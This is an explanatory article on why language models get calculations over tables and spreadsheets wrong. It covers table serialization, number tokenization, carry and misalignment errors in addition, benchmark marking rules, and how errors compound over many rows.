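# Language Model Errors in Calculations over Tables and Spreadsheets, and the Need for Precise Definitions

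## What happens when a language model calculates from a table?

A large language model is a program trained on an enormous body of writing to predict what text comes next. The same ability lets it answer questions, draft reports and write software. People also give these models structured data, meaning data arranged in labelled rows and columns, as in a spreadsheet, a CSV file (plain text with commas between the cells) or a database table. They then ask for a total, a ratio or an average. A wrong answer usually looks just like a right one because it has the expected units and a believable size.

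Take a company with three stores and these figures for last quarter:

| Store | Revenue | Profit | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 100,000 | 20,000 | |
| South | 300,000 | 30,000 | |
| West | 50,000 | 17,500 | Closed during the quarter |

A manager gives the table to a language model and asks, "What was our average profit margin last quarter?" Profit margin is profit divided by revenue, so North's margin is 20,000 / 100,000, or 20%. The calculations are simple, but the question has several defensible answers, and the model can make a mistake before it does any arithmetic.

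### From grid to text

A language model reads and writes tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a few digits. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it selects one, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Each run of the model is called a forward pass. This loop contains no separate calculator, so any arithmetic has to happen inside the forward passes.

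It therefore matters how a model's vocabulary divides up numbers. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, illustrate this with the sum 347 + 231 = 578. Llama 3 has a single token for 578 and must determine all three digits in one forward pass. Qwen 2 and Mistral split numbers into digits, so they write 5, then 7, then 8, and each pass can use the digits already written. Larger numbers need several tokens in either kind of model. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open GPT models have a token for every number of one to three digits. South's revenue of 300000 therefore takes at least two tokens in those models and six in a Qwen model. Thousands separators seem to do little harm. In the tests in *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy*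 (2026), most models could treat formatted numbers much like plain ones, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the notable exception.

A grid has two dimensions and a sequence of tokens has one, so some piece of software must first turn the table into a single run of text. Researchers call this step serialization. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (2025) names Markdown, which separates columns with vertical bars, as the most common format. As CSV, the store table looks like this:

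```
Store,Revenue,Profit,Note
North,100000,20000,
South,300000,30000,
West,50000,17500,Closed during the quarter
```

A person can add up the revenue column by reading down it. In the serialized version, 300000 is no longer directly below 100000, because the rest of North's row and South's name come between them. In a sheet with forty columns, thirty-nine other cells would separate them. *MMTU* (Xing, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this by planting a fact in one cell of a real table and asking models to retrieve it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, was right 81% of the time at 50 rows and 5 columns, but 43% of the time at 5 rows and 50 columns. The weakness has since shrunk considerably, and GPT-5 scored 92% on the benchmark's version of this task.

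Serialization also loses information. *FinSheet-Bench* (Ravnik, Ličen and colleagues, 2026) describes how its script converts an Excel workbook. The script goes through each sheet from left to right and top to bottom and writes out the value of every cell. It replaces formulas with their last computed results. Where several cells were merged into one heading, it puts the text in the first cell and leaves the others empty. It drops bold type, fill colours and borders, although bold type often marks a subtotal in financial sheets. A model that mistakes a subtotal for an ordinary row may count the same money twice. The script also includes hidden rows without marking them as hidden.

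The CSV text of the store table shows West's closure because the closure has its own column. If the bookkeeper had greyed out the row or attached a comment instead, the text would show three ordinary stores. Loading a workbook into a data frame, the table object that Python programmers use, also keeps the values but drops the formats, comments and drawings, as Garre, Mehta and Chen (2026) point out in *GDP.xlsx*, a benchmark of 70 workplace requests about spreadsheets and CSV files.

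Richer formats such as HTML can record merged cells, but they use more tokens. In *LTEM*, Kim, Kang and Jung (2026) serialized 1,089 synthetic tables in six formats. The average table took 149 tokens as CSV and 392 as HTML. Accuracy across five models was nearly the same, at 80.8% for CSV and 81.2% for HTML. That result may not carry over to large, messy sheets. Most of the tables had fewer than about ten rows, and the researchers kept only questions on which two small models agreed with the model that wrote the answers, which probably favoured easy ones. On real tables, though, Xing and colleagues found that the newest models they tested depended less on format than earlier models had.

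### Three ways to reach a number

Suppose the manager asks only for total revenue. The model can write 450,000 without writing out any steps, but then it has to do the whole addition in the few forward passes that produce those digits.

The model can also write out intermediate steps, such as "100,000 plus 300,000 is 400,000, plus 50,000 is 450,000." It reads each step when it writes the next, so the text serves as scratch paper. Developers now train models to do this at length before they answer, and market the result as "reasoning" or "thinking". Ravnik and colleagues tested two models with and without reasoning on the same financial spreadsheets, and neither model could run code. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 rose from 57.7% to 80.4% correct, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 66.7% to 80.2%. They caution that vendors change several things at once when a user switches reasoning on, so the written steps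 may not account for the whole gain. Reasoning also increased GPT-5.2's output from 106 tokens per question to 1,118. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2025) say that leading models use too many reasoning tokens on basic calculations, partly because their vocabularies split one number into several tokens.

In direct calculation, the model produces the number itself, with or without written steps, and runs no code. The model can instead write a program for a computer to run. For total revenue, one line of Python is enough, `df["Revenue"].sum()`, and the Python interpreter does the adding. The model then reads the output and reports it.

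A model that works this way usually does so as an agent, working in repeated steps with tools such as a file reader and a code interpreter. It might list the sheets, print the first rows, find the Note column, write the calculation, and run it again after an error message. In GDP.xlsx, each agent gets a terminal, Python with spreadsheet libraries, the LibreOffice office suite, and up to 200 turns and an hour per request. Running code removes most computing errors, but the model still determines what the code computes.

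Office software has moved in the same direction. Microsoft tested a COPILOT function that put a model's reply directly in an Excel cell, but told users to do numerical calculations with ordinary formulas such as SUM instead. The function never fully launched. TechRadar's *Microsoft is dropping its Excel Copilot function after only a year* reported Microsoft's announcement that it would withdraw the function on 14 September 2026. Microsoft's *What is Copilot in Excel?* says the remaining assistant can plan, run and verify results in the workbook, but warns that it can misinterpret information.

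### Five places to go wrong

Whichever way the model calculates, it must complete five stages to answer the manager: interpreting the request, finding the cells, choosing the formula, computing, and reporting the result.

Interpretation is the hardest to check from outside. The table doesn't show whether a store that closed partway through the quarter belongs in "our" average, whether South, with six times West's revenue, should count for more than West, or whether "last quarter" follows the calendar or the company's financial year. Garre and colleagues observe that people who use a workbook every day know which tab is out of date and which figure the finance department trusts, but that the file rarely has these rules written down in one place.

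Finding the right cells is easy in a table with three rows but much harder in a real workbook. Xing and colleagues examined a sample of model errors by hand and found that the largest group, 38%, came from misunderstanding the table. In one case, the model chose the correct operation but miscounted the columns and used the fifth instead of the sixth.

The model then needs a formula that matches the chosen quantity. If it divides profit by cost instead of revenue, it calculates the markup rather than the profit margin, and gets 25% for North instead of 20%. Even with the right cells and formula, it can make an arithmetic error, such as adding the three revenue figures to get 440,000 instead of 450,000.

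A model can calculate a result correctly but report it incorrectly or incompletely. For example, it might write a ratio of 0.2 as "0.2%" instead of 20%. One of the marking criteria in GDP.xlsx penalises answers that give amounts in pounds when the task calls for dollars. If the model gives a percentage without mentioning West, the manager cannot tell which stores it covers.

Most of these failures are either execution errors or interpretation errors. In an execution error, the intended calculation was clear, but the model carried it out wrongly or on the wrong cells, as with the 440,000. In an interpretation error, the model correctly carried out a calculation other than the one the asker meant. Better arithmetic doesn't prevent interpretation errors, but an operational definition helps. It defines a quantity by the exact steps that produce it, so that anyone who follows them gets the same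 number. An instruction that names the stores, the dates, the two columns and the order of the operations comes much closer to an operational definition than "average profit margin" does.

A wrong answer alone seldom shows whether the model misread a cell or made an arithmetic error. Ravnik and colleagues suspect that faulty calculation explains more of their models' failures than lost formatting does, but they leave an experiment to separate misreadings from arithmetic errors for future work.

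### How benchmarks mark the answers

Researchers measure how often models fail by giving them fixed sets of questions, called benchmarks, and marking the replies. Most of these benchmarks have a reference answer for each question, which is the answer counted as correct. Ravnik and colleagues computed their reference answers with Python functions, from tables they had tidied by hand.

Exact match is the simplest rule, which requires the reply to equal the reference answer, usually after a program has removed trivial differences such as spacing. It penalises differences in notation as well as errors, since "0.2" and "20%" are different strings. In a test by Kim and colleagues on tables in CSV form, 80.8% of the models' replies passed an exact match, while 94.0% passed when a program extracted the numbers and compared them within a tolerance. Differences in notation presumably account for much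 of that gap.

A tolerance accepts any number close enough to the reference. In FinSheet-Bench, an answer *a* passes if it is less than 5% off the expected value *e*, or |*a* − *e*| / |*e*| < 0.05. A stricter first pass uses 2.5%. Ravnik and colleagues wanted 12.3 and 12.34 to count as the same answer, which is reasonable, but 5% allows much larger differences. With a reference of 450,000, anything between 427,500 and 472,500 passes. The faulty total of 440,000 is off by 2.2%, so it would pass even the stricter test. In a sheet of a hundred companies of similar size, a model could leave four of them out of a total and still pass. The wide band makes some sense for a small multiple such as 1.2, because rounding to one decimal place can shift the value by 4%, but it hides real mistakes in totals in the hundreds of thousands. Ravnik and colleagues note that a 5% error in a valuation could misrepresent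 millions.

Models often reply in whole sentences, which makes their answers harder to mark. Wolff and Hulsebos (2025), in *How well do LLMs reason over tabular data, really?*, show that measures of textual similarity are nearly useless for this. When asked for the population of a city with 1,375 inhabitants, one reply gave that figure and another gave 45,000. BERTScore, a common similarity measure, rated the correct reply 0.83 and the incorrect one 0.81. Multiple choice is also flawed, because it shows the model the correct answer. A small Qwen model did about 30 points better on averages, and 60 points better on subtractions, when it could pick from a list. Wolff and Hulsebos recommend using a second language model as judge. Their judge accepted 95.8% of the replies that human annotators had marked correct and rejected 99.2% of those marked incorrect.

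GDP.xlsx grades each reply against a list of yes-or-no criteria, about eleven on average, instead of a single reference answer. A judge model that can open the workbook checks each criterion. Some criteria require every item of a set, others forbid any extra item, and a reply passes only if it meets them all. The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 38.3% of its attempts. The best score on FinSheet-Bench, from the older Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 82.4%. This difference doesn't show that models got worse during 2026, because the tasks differ and FinSheet-Bench accepts an answer that is off by 5%, while GDP.xlsx fails a reply for a single omission.

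Benchmarks with one reference answer per question are also limited because their builders try to remove ambiguity. Xing and colleagues removed about 8% of their original questions after a model flagged them as ambiguous or their answers as incorrect. Wolff and Hulsebos rewrote the question "Where is the 16S21E21G001S?", about a measuring station, to ask for the county, because the data also held the station's coordinates. Either team would probably have removed or rewritten the manager's question about average profit margin.

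## Why do language models make mistakes in a single sum or product?

If a model gets 100,000 + 300,000 wrong, the mistake is in the arithmetic, because the question is unambiguous and there is no cell to find. Researchers have traced many of these mistakes to how models represent numbers and the order in which they write digits.

### How a model represents and adds numbers

A model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called the token's embedding, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers that change them. No rule in the program places 42 after 41, so any order among the number tokens has to come from training.

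That training produces something like a set of dials. Zhou and colleagues showed in 2024 that parts of a number's vector rise and fall in regular waves, called Fourier features, as the number grows (as summarized in *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026). On a dial with period 10, each unit turns the pointer by 36 degrees, so 7 sits at 252 degrees and 8 at 288. Adding them gives 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees. The pointer therefore lands on 5, the last digit of 15. This dial can't distinguish 5 from 15, so the model also needs a rough estimate of the answer's size. Zhou and colleagues found slow waves that approximate this size and fast waves that carry exact remainders, in different parts of the model.

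If a dial moves forward along a line while its pointer turns, the tip of the pointer traces a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a generalised helix. They propose that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b* and uses that to produce the answer. Changing these helices inside the models changed their answers to addition and subtraction problems.

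The starting vectors, or embeddings, are surprisingly exact. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small program that reads a quantity out of a model's vectors. They used models with one token for every integer from 0 to 999 and tested the probe on numbers left out of its training. A probe designed to detect wave patterns in the vectors recovered the right integer almost every time. In the smallest Llama 3 model it failed on only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. When the researchers adjusted those four embeddings to fit the wave pattern, the error rate on sums involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%, so bad embeddings cause some mistakes. But in every model they analysed, most of the wrong answers involved only numbers that the probe read correctly, so something must also go wrong later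 in the calculation.

Researchers still disagree about the exact shape of models' number representations. Kadlčík and colleagues found that one model, OLMo 2 32B, barely shows the wave pattern and still gets only 0.05% of short sums wrong. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) compared candidate shapes for quantities such as the operands and the carry in GPT-J, Llama and Pythia. In the raw data, a ribbon fitted best in 24 of 33 cases and a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, in 8. There is stronger evidence that models compute with some such structure. In *a geometric calculator*, the AI research company Goodfire located an addition module in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers, days and months. Goodfire could change the model's answers by moving points around the circles.

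### Adding from the wrong end

Models also seem to treat the digits of a number separately. Bolton and colleagues report that Baeumel and colleagues found in 2025 that models use different circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even when the vocabulary has a single token for the whole number. Yan's *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) probed Llama 3 8B layer by layer and found that the early layers encode the layout of the formula, the middle layers contain the sum of each column and signs of a carry, and the deeper layers contain the digits of the result.

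This is close to the method that children learn at school, with one awkward difference. Children start at the right, so they know each carry before they need it. A model that answers directly writes the leftmost digit first. Compare two sums that differ in one digit:

```
  5264        5264
+ 3143      + 3133
------      ------
  8407        8397
```

The model has to write the hundreds digit before the tens digit. In both sums, the hundreds column adds up to 3. The tens on the left add up to 10 and produce a carry, so the hundreds digit becomes 4, while the tens on the right add up to 9 and the hundreds digit stays 3. To get the hundreds digit right, the model must take the tens column into account, and if that column adds up to 9, it must also take the units into account, because a carry from them would raise the 9 to 10. Baeumel and colleagues, in another paper from 2025, attributed errors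 in sums of several numbers to models' inability to anticipate such chains of carries. A model that writes out its working can start from the right and avoid the problem.

### Two mistakes that explain most wrong sums

The largest test of plain addition comes from Google. For *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (February 2026) drew 100 pairs of random numbers at every length from 1 to 100 digits, with both numbers in a pair the same length. They sent all 10,000 problems to each model with the prompt "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They marked generously, ignoring commas and accepting any reply that contained the correct sum. The paper covers OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemma 3 27B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the last tested both with and without the ability to run code.

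Without code, every model fell well below 100% accuracy as the numbers grew, and most made some errors at 20 digits. Some models did better on certain longer numbers than on slightly shorter ones, which is odd if they are using the school method with a fixed chance of error at each step.

Most of the wrong answers fit one of two patterns. In a misalignment error, the model adds the numbers as if someone had written one of them a few columns too far to the left or right. With 555,555 and 123,456, a shift of one place looks like this:

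```
   correct       misaligned
   555555         5555550
 + 123456       +  123456
 --------       ---------
   679011         5679006
```

Bie and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if its first six digits matched those of the sum with one number shifted by up to ten places in either direction. In this example, any wrong answer that starts with 567900 would count. They didn't require the remaining digits to match, because models tend to make further errors in addition to the first. A random answer would meet this test about 0.002% of the time.

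In a close-carry error, the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10, counting any carry that came in from the right. In the pair of sums above, a model that misses the carry in 5,264 + 3,143 writes 8,307 instead of 8,407, and one that adds an unneeded carry in 5,264 + 3,133 writes 8,497 instead of 8,397. The researchers classified each wrong answer by its first wrong digit from the left.

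| Model | Share of mistakes that were misalignment or close-carry errors | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes were close carries, while most of those by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were misalignment errors. Some models also produced runaway answers, which had at least 50% more digits than the true sum and were occasionally thousands of digits long.

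Tokens seem to explain part of the misalignment. GPT-5's tokenizer splits a number into groups of three digits from the left and leaves any remainder at the end, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. GPT-5 was noticeably more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often misaligned digits by exactly three places, the width of a full token, while the Gemini and Gemma models, which use one token per digit, were usually off by one place. Models with one digit per token tended to make more misalignment errors overall, so Bie and colleagues suggest that long tokens may help and that the harm comes from mixing token lengths.

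Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did far better, because it usually computed the sum with a short Python script. It still got some sums wrong, either because it never called the tool or because it miscopied the script's result into its reply.

### How small risks add up in a long sum

If each close carry is a separate risk, longer sums should fail at a predictable rate. Suppose that a model gets any one close carry wrong with probability *p*, whatever happened at the others, and makes no other mistakes. A sum with *n* close carries then comes out right with probability

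(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* = 0.02 and ten close carries, the chance of a correct answer is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so a model that is 98% reliable at each close carry still gets almost one answer in five wrong.

About a fifth of the columns in a random sum have a close carry, because ten of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9 and nine add up to 10. Numbers therefore need about 50 digits to produce ten close carries on average. A sum of 12-digit numbers has two or three, and with the same 2% risk at each, the model would get it right about 95% of the time.

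Bie and colleagues tested the independence assumption on sums with exactly 15 close carries, which were typically about 75 digits long. They set *p* for each model to match its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries it got right before its first error. Under independence, the chance of exactly *i* correct carries before the first error is *p*(1 − *p*)^*i*. The counts often followed this curve closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B. Several models did better than the curve at the last close carry, nearest the right-hand end. The formula describes carrying errors fairly well, but it leaves out misalignment, which can ruin a whole answer at once.

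### Why nines and tens are the hard columns

The formula uses the 2% without explaining it. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such a risk in *The Shape of Addition*. They gave 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers to Qwen3-4B, a small open model that reads one digit per token, and examined the vectors from its final layer.

Their central quantity is the carry potential, Φ, which measures how much the columns to the right push towards a carry. If *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the column after that, and so on, then

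Φ = *r*₁/10 + *r*₂/100 + *r*₃/1000 + …

The true carry is Φ rounded down to a whole number. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens add up to 14 and the units to 11, so at the hundreds digit Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model never works out the carry as a whole number from the start. It estimates Φ with some random noise and then rounds down, which they call noisy quantisation. At 1.51 a little noise makes no difference. At 1.98, a slight overestimate pushes the value past 2 and the digit comes out one too high. If δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point and σ the typical size of the noise, the chance of an error is

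*P* = *Q*(δ/σ) + *Q*((1 − δ)/σ)

where *Q*(*x*) is the chance that a value from the standard bell curve exceeds *x*. The first term covers missed carries and the second covers invented ones. Plotted against Φ, the error rate should look like a row of bathtubs, low in the middle and steep near each whole number. The off-by-one errors of Qwen3-4B followed that shape fairly well, with σ of about 0.05 and an R² of 0.80, meaning that the curve accounts for about 80% of the variation in the error rate.

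This fits with Google's close carries. In a sum of two numbers, when a column's digits add up to 9, Φ for the digit to its left lies between 0.9 and 1. When they add up to 10, Φ lies between 1 and 1.1. Close carries are therefore the cases where Φ is within 0.1 of the threshold. For 5,264 + 3,143, Φ at the hundreds digit is 1.07, and with σ = 0.05 the formula gives an 8% risk of missing the carry. For 5,264 + 3,133, Φ is 0.97 and the risk of adding a false carry is 27%. These percentages only illustrate the shape of the curve, since the noise level comes from one small model on much longer sums.

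A further experiment supports the idea that carries are the weak point. Wen and colleagues used one probe to read the column sum from the model's vectors and another to read the carry potential, and overrode the model's digit when it was inconsistent with both. This raised the share of correct digits from 86.3% to 89.6%, so the vectors contained useful information that the model's output did not reflect. Accuracy reached 96.0% when the researchers replaced the probe's carry with the true one, but only 90.5% when they replaced the probe's column sum instead.

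The main test of the theory used one model and one operation. Wen and colleagues think models with multi-digit tokens work similarly, but expect the carry signal to be harder to isolate in them.

### Products fail differently

Multiplication by hand is a series of additions, so it might produce the same kind of error. Bolton and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 16,991 products, from one-digit by one-digit up to three-digit by four-digit. They gave five small open models at most ten tokens per answer, which left no room for written steps. The best, Qwen3.5-0.8B, got 60.8% right, while Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% and Llama 3.2 3B got 25.0%.

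The bathtub pattern did not appear for two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B. The noisy quantisation curve had an R² of −1.74, so a flat line would have described the errors better. One probable reason is that carries in multiplication are larger and more interdependent. When three numbers are added, the carry potential stays below 3. In 99 × 99, the tens column collects 81 + 81 = 162 from the partial products plus a carry of 8 from the units, and passes on 17. The model also has to form the partial products before it can add them, and an error in any of them affects the column sums.

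Noisy quantisation cannot produce the kind of errors that did appear. Qwen3.5-2B wrote 3,542 wrong tens digits, and 92.7% of them had the same parity as the right one. Random guessing would give 44.4%, because four of the nine wrong digits share the parity of the right one. For example, when this model gets the tens digit of 47 × 36 = 1,692 wrong, it is far more likely to write 1,672 than 1,682. A carry that is off by one always changes the parity of the tens digit, so such carry errors can't explain this pattern.

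Dials might explain this effect. A dial with period 2 shows only whether a number is odd or even, and it could stay accurate while the dial that determines the exact digit becomes inaccurate. Bolton and colleagues suggest something like this but didn't look inside the models to check. The effect also didn't hold for every model or every column. It was weaker in Qwen3.5-0.8B (69.5%) and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (67.9%), and Llama and Gemma were at chance level, perhaps because they got so many products wrong that their errors were close to guesses. In the leftmost columns of the largest products, Qwen3.5-2B mostly made off-by-one errors.

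### Newer models

Scores without tools improved greatly during 2026, at least for models that reason at length before they answer. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), published in August, reports results for GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on basic number tasks. With longer numbers, GPT-5.4 scored 40.2% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 50.0%. Gemini 3 rose from 63.4% with minimal thinking to 85.0% with high thinking, but used 21 times as many tokens. On shorter numbers, the extra thinking lowered its score from 92.5% to 86.4%. These scores are averages over sums, fractions, rounding, scientific notation and other tasks, so they don't give an error rate for plain addition.

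In *Sketchpad*, Mohsenvand (2026) reports running the leading models on 31 October 2026 at high reasoning settings, with up to 32,768 tokens per answer and 20 problems at each length. The table shows some of the scores out of 20.

| Model | 10-digit sums | 30-digit sums | 100-digit sums | 1,000-digit sums | 6-digit products | 20-digit products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 20 | 20 |
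| Claude Opus 5.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17 | 20 | 20 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 20 | 20 | 20 | 9 | 20 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 20 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| GLM-5.3 | 20 | 19 | 11 | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 20 | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18 | 12 | 8 | 0 | 15 | 7 |

The first three models made no mistakes at any length that Google had tested. Google's finding that every frontier model breaks down within 100 digits therefore no longer holds, although its prompt asked for just the answer, so longer reasoning may explain some of the difference. The samples are also small, and sixty correct sums out of sixty are still compatible with a true error rate of nearly 5%.

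Most open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, failed mainly by running out of tokens, which a user would notice. When GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 got very long sums wrong, they instead returned finished answers that looked just like correct ones.

Mohsenvand's own system, Sketchpad, enables even a tiny network to add without error. Qwen3.5-0.8B got none of the ten-digit sums right by itself. In Sketchpad, a conventional program lays out the sum on a grid and shows the model three cells at a time: the carry, the top digit and the bottom digit. The model supplies the result for that column, and the program writes it down. The digits can't be misaligned, and the carry is written in a cell, so the model doesn't have to estimate it. All the operations together need only 2,446 different views. Mohsenvand trained the model on these, checked every one, and proved that a model that is right on all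 of them is right on numbers of any length, provided that the surrounding program is correct. A second proof shows that no finite set of tests can give the same guarantee when each step may read all the earlier ones, as in ordinary written reasoning.

### Figures of the size found in tables

Figures in business tables rarely exceed 12 digits, which is enough for nine billion dollars counted in cents. At that size, a leading model from late 2026 that reasons before answering will seldom get a single sum or product wrong. The dramatic failures in these experiments mostly involve numbers too long to come up in bookkeeping.

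Small models that answer at once can get single sums wrong. In June 2025, Kadlčík and colleagues measured error rates on sums of two numbers below 500. The rate was 22.2% for OLMo 2 1B, 2.6% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 0.24% for Llama 3 8B and zero for Phi 4 15B. Products are harder. In the October 2026 study, Qwen3.5-2B correctly calculated only 26.5% of products of two three-digit numbers, and multiplying a price by a quantity is an everyday spreadsheet task. Ni calls division the hardest of the four basic operations. Mohsenvand's comparison of frontier models included no divisions, although calculating a profit margin requires one.

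Tables also mix numbers of different lengths, which Google's test did not. GPT-5's tokenizer splits South's revenue of 300000 into 300 and 000, but West's 50000 into 500 and 00. Both first tokens have three digits, but the 300 is in thousands and the 500 is in hundreds. Bie and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse in which GPT-4 was more accurate when separators grouped the digits in threes from the right, so writing 50,000 may help a model of that type.

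The mistakes that remain are hard to spot by eye. A careful reader will catch a misaligned sum, like the 5,679,006 above, because it is usually several times too large. But a missed carry that turns 8,407 into 8,307 is off by only 1.2%, and would pass the 5% tolerance in FinSheet-Bench. Bolton and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B's wrong products were off by only 1.1% on average. Totalling a column also takes one addition per row, so even a small risk of error in each addition can build up.

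## How does accuracy change with more rows and more steps?

The largest spreadsheet in FinSheet-Bench, the private-equity benchmark by Ravnik and colleagues, lists 152 companies. To total one of its columns by direct calculation, a model has to find 152 cells and add their values. The risk of an error grows with the number of rows, as it does with the number of close carries in a long sum. If the model handles each row correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others, it gets all *n* rows right with probability *p*ⁿ. The chance of a correct total over 152 rows is about 86% at *p* = 0.999 and about 22% at *p* = 0.99.

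| Chance of handling one row correctly | 10 rows | 152 rows | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 22% | under 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 86% | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 90% |

To get 95% of such totals right, a model could make only about one mistake per 3,000 rows. On a test with a few hundred simple questions, that model would be hard to distinguish from one that makes a mistake every 300 rows.

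### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that mistakes are independent, but a model that picks the wrong column gets every row wrong. The error rate for single cells therefore doesn't determine the error rate for totals. For example, two models could each misread 1% of the cells in a set of 152-row tables. If the first model's mistakes are scattered at random, it gets 22% of its totals right. If the second uses the wrong column in one table out of every hundred and reads the rest perfectly, it gets 99% right.

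Models differ in how their mistakes cluster. In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) gave models between 2 and 2,000 short items, such as reviews or small arithmetic problems, and asked for each item's result and an overall count or sum. Grok 4 Fast got at least one item wrong in 22.4% of its runs, and its failed runs contained 117 wrong items on average. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 13.4% and 5.5.

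The formula also leaves out cases where a model makes a mistake but still gets the right answer. A model that reasons at length may notice a mistake and correct it, two mistakes can cancel out, and a misread cell often makes no difference when the question asks for the largest value. These cases make the formula underestimate accuracy. However, it overestimates accuracy if *p* falls as the work goes on, and there is good evidence that *p* can fall.

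### Adding with nothing to plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to work out how long a task a model can complete. If it must succeed with probability *s*, the longest task it can manage has about

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. With *s* = 0.5, a model that gets 99% of steps right reaches 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right reaches 693. An improvement of 0.9 percentage points, which would look negligible on a test of single steps, makes the manageable task ten times longer.

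When a model fails at a long task, it may have chosen the wrong steps or carried out the right steps badly. Sinha and colleagues call choosing the steps planning and carrying them out execution, and they designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user gives a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and replies with the new total. If the first two words are "chair" (14) and "river" (−30), the correct replies are 14 and −16.

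The researchers first tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models without written reasoning. All but the smallest model in each family were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet within 15 turns, even the best model, Qwen3 32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Errors carried over from earlier totals can't explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. To separate two other possible causes, the conversation's growing length and the model's own mistakes in it, they rewrote the earlier replies so that a chosen share were wrong and measured accuracy at turn 100.

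Both explanations were partly right. Even with a flawless history, the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does reduce accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers put more wrong totals into the history, an effect they call self-conditioning. The models are trained to predict text, and another error is a likely continuation of a record full of errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy from length alone, but wrong totals in the history still made them less accurate. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped, but only because the task never requires anything older than the latest total.

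By contrast, Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were right or wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that rewarding these models during training for solving the task weakens their tendency to continue a pattern. The models' written reasoning also didn't refer to their earlier answers.

Totalling a column is more like a second version of the task, in which the model gets all the words at once. Without written steps, none of the models tested could reliably total more than about six numbers. The table shows the longest lists that reasoning models totalled correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the error rates calculated from these lengths with the formula, which assumes that the error rate is constant and mistakes are independent.

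| Model | Longest list | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

At these rates, GPT-5 would total 152 numbers correctly about 98% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 75% of the time. Both models are from 2025, and the researchers ran only 20 to 50 trials for each. Newer models make fewer mistakes per step, but the mistakes still compound. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested agents on long command-line tasks. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 88% of the segments it reached, and GLM-5.3-Flash passed 74%. Over six segments, 47% of Claude Sonnet 5.5's runs and 16% of GLM-5.3-Flash's had no failures.

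### Financial spreadsheets

Real spreadsheets are much messier than a dictionary of two-digit numbers. For FinSheet-Bench, Ravnik and colleagues took eight workbooks that private-equity managers had sent to investors, kept the layouts, replaced all the values and added rows. They also made two variants of each workbook by removing about a third of the rows and rearranging the columns, for a total of 24 files with between 22 and 152 companies. Ten model configurations, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to Gemini 3.1 Pro, received each file as text and answered up to 22 questions about it without running code. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, with 82.4% of its answers correct.

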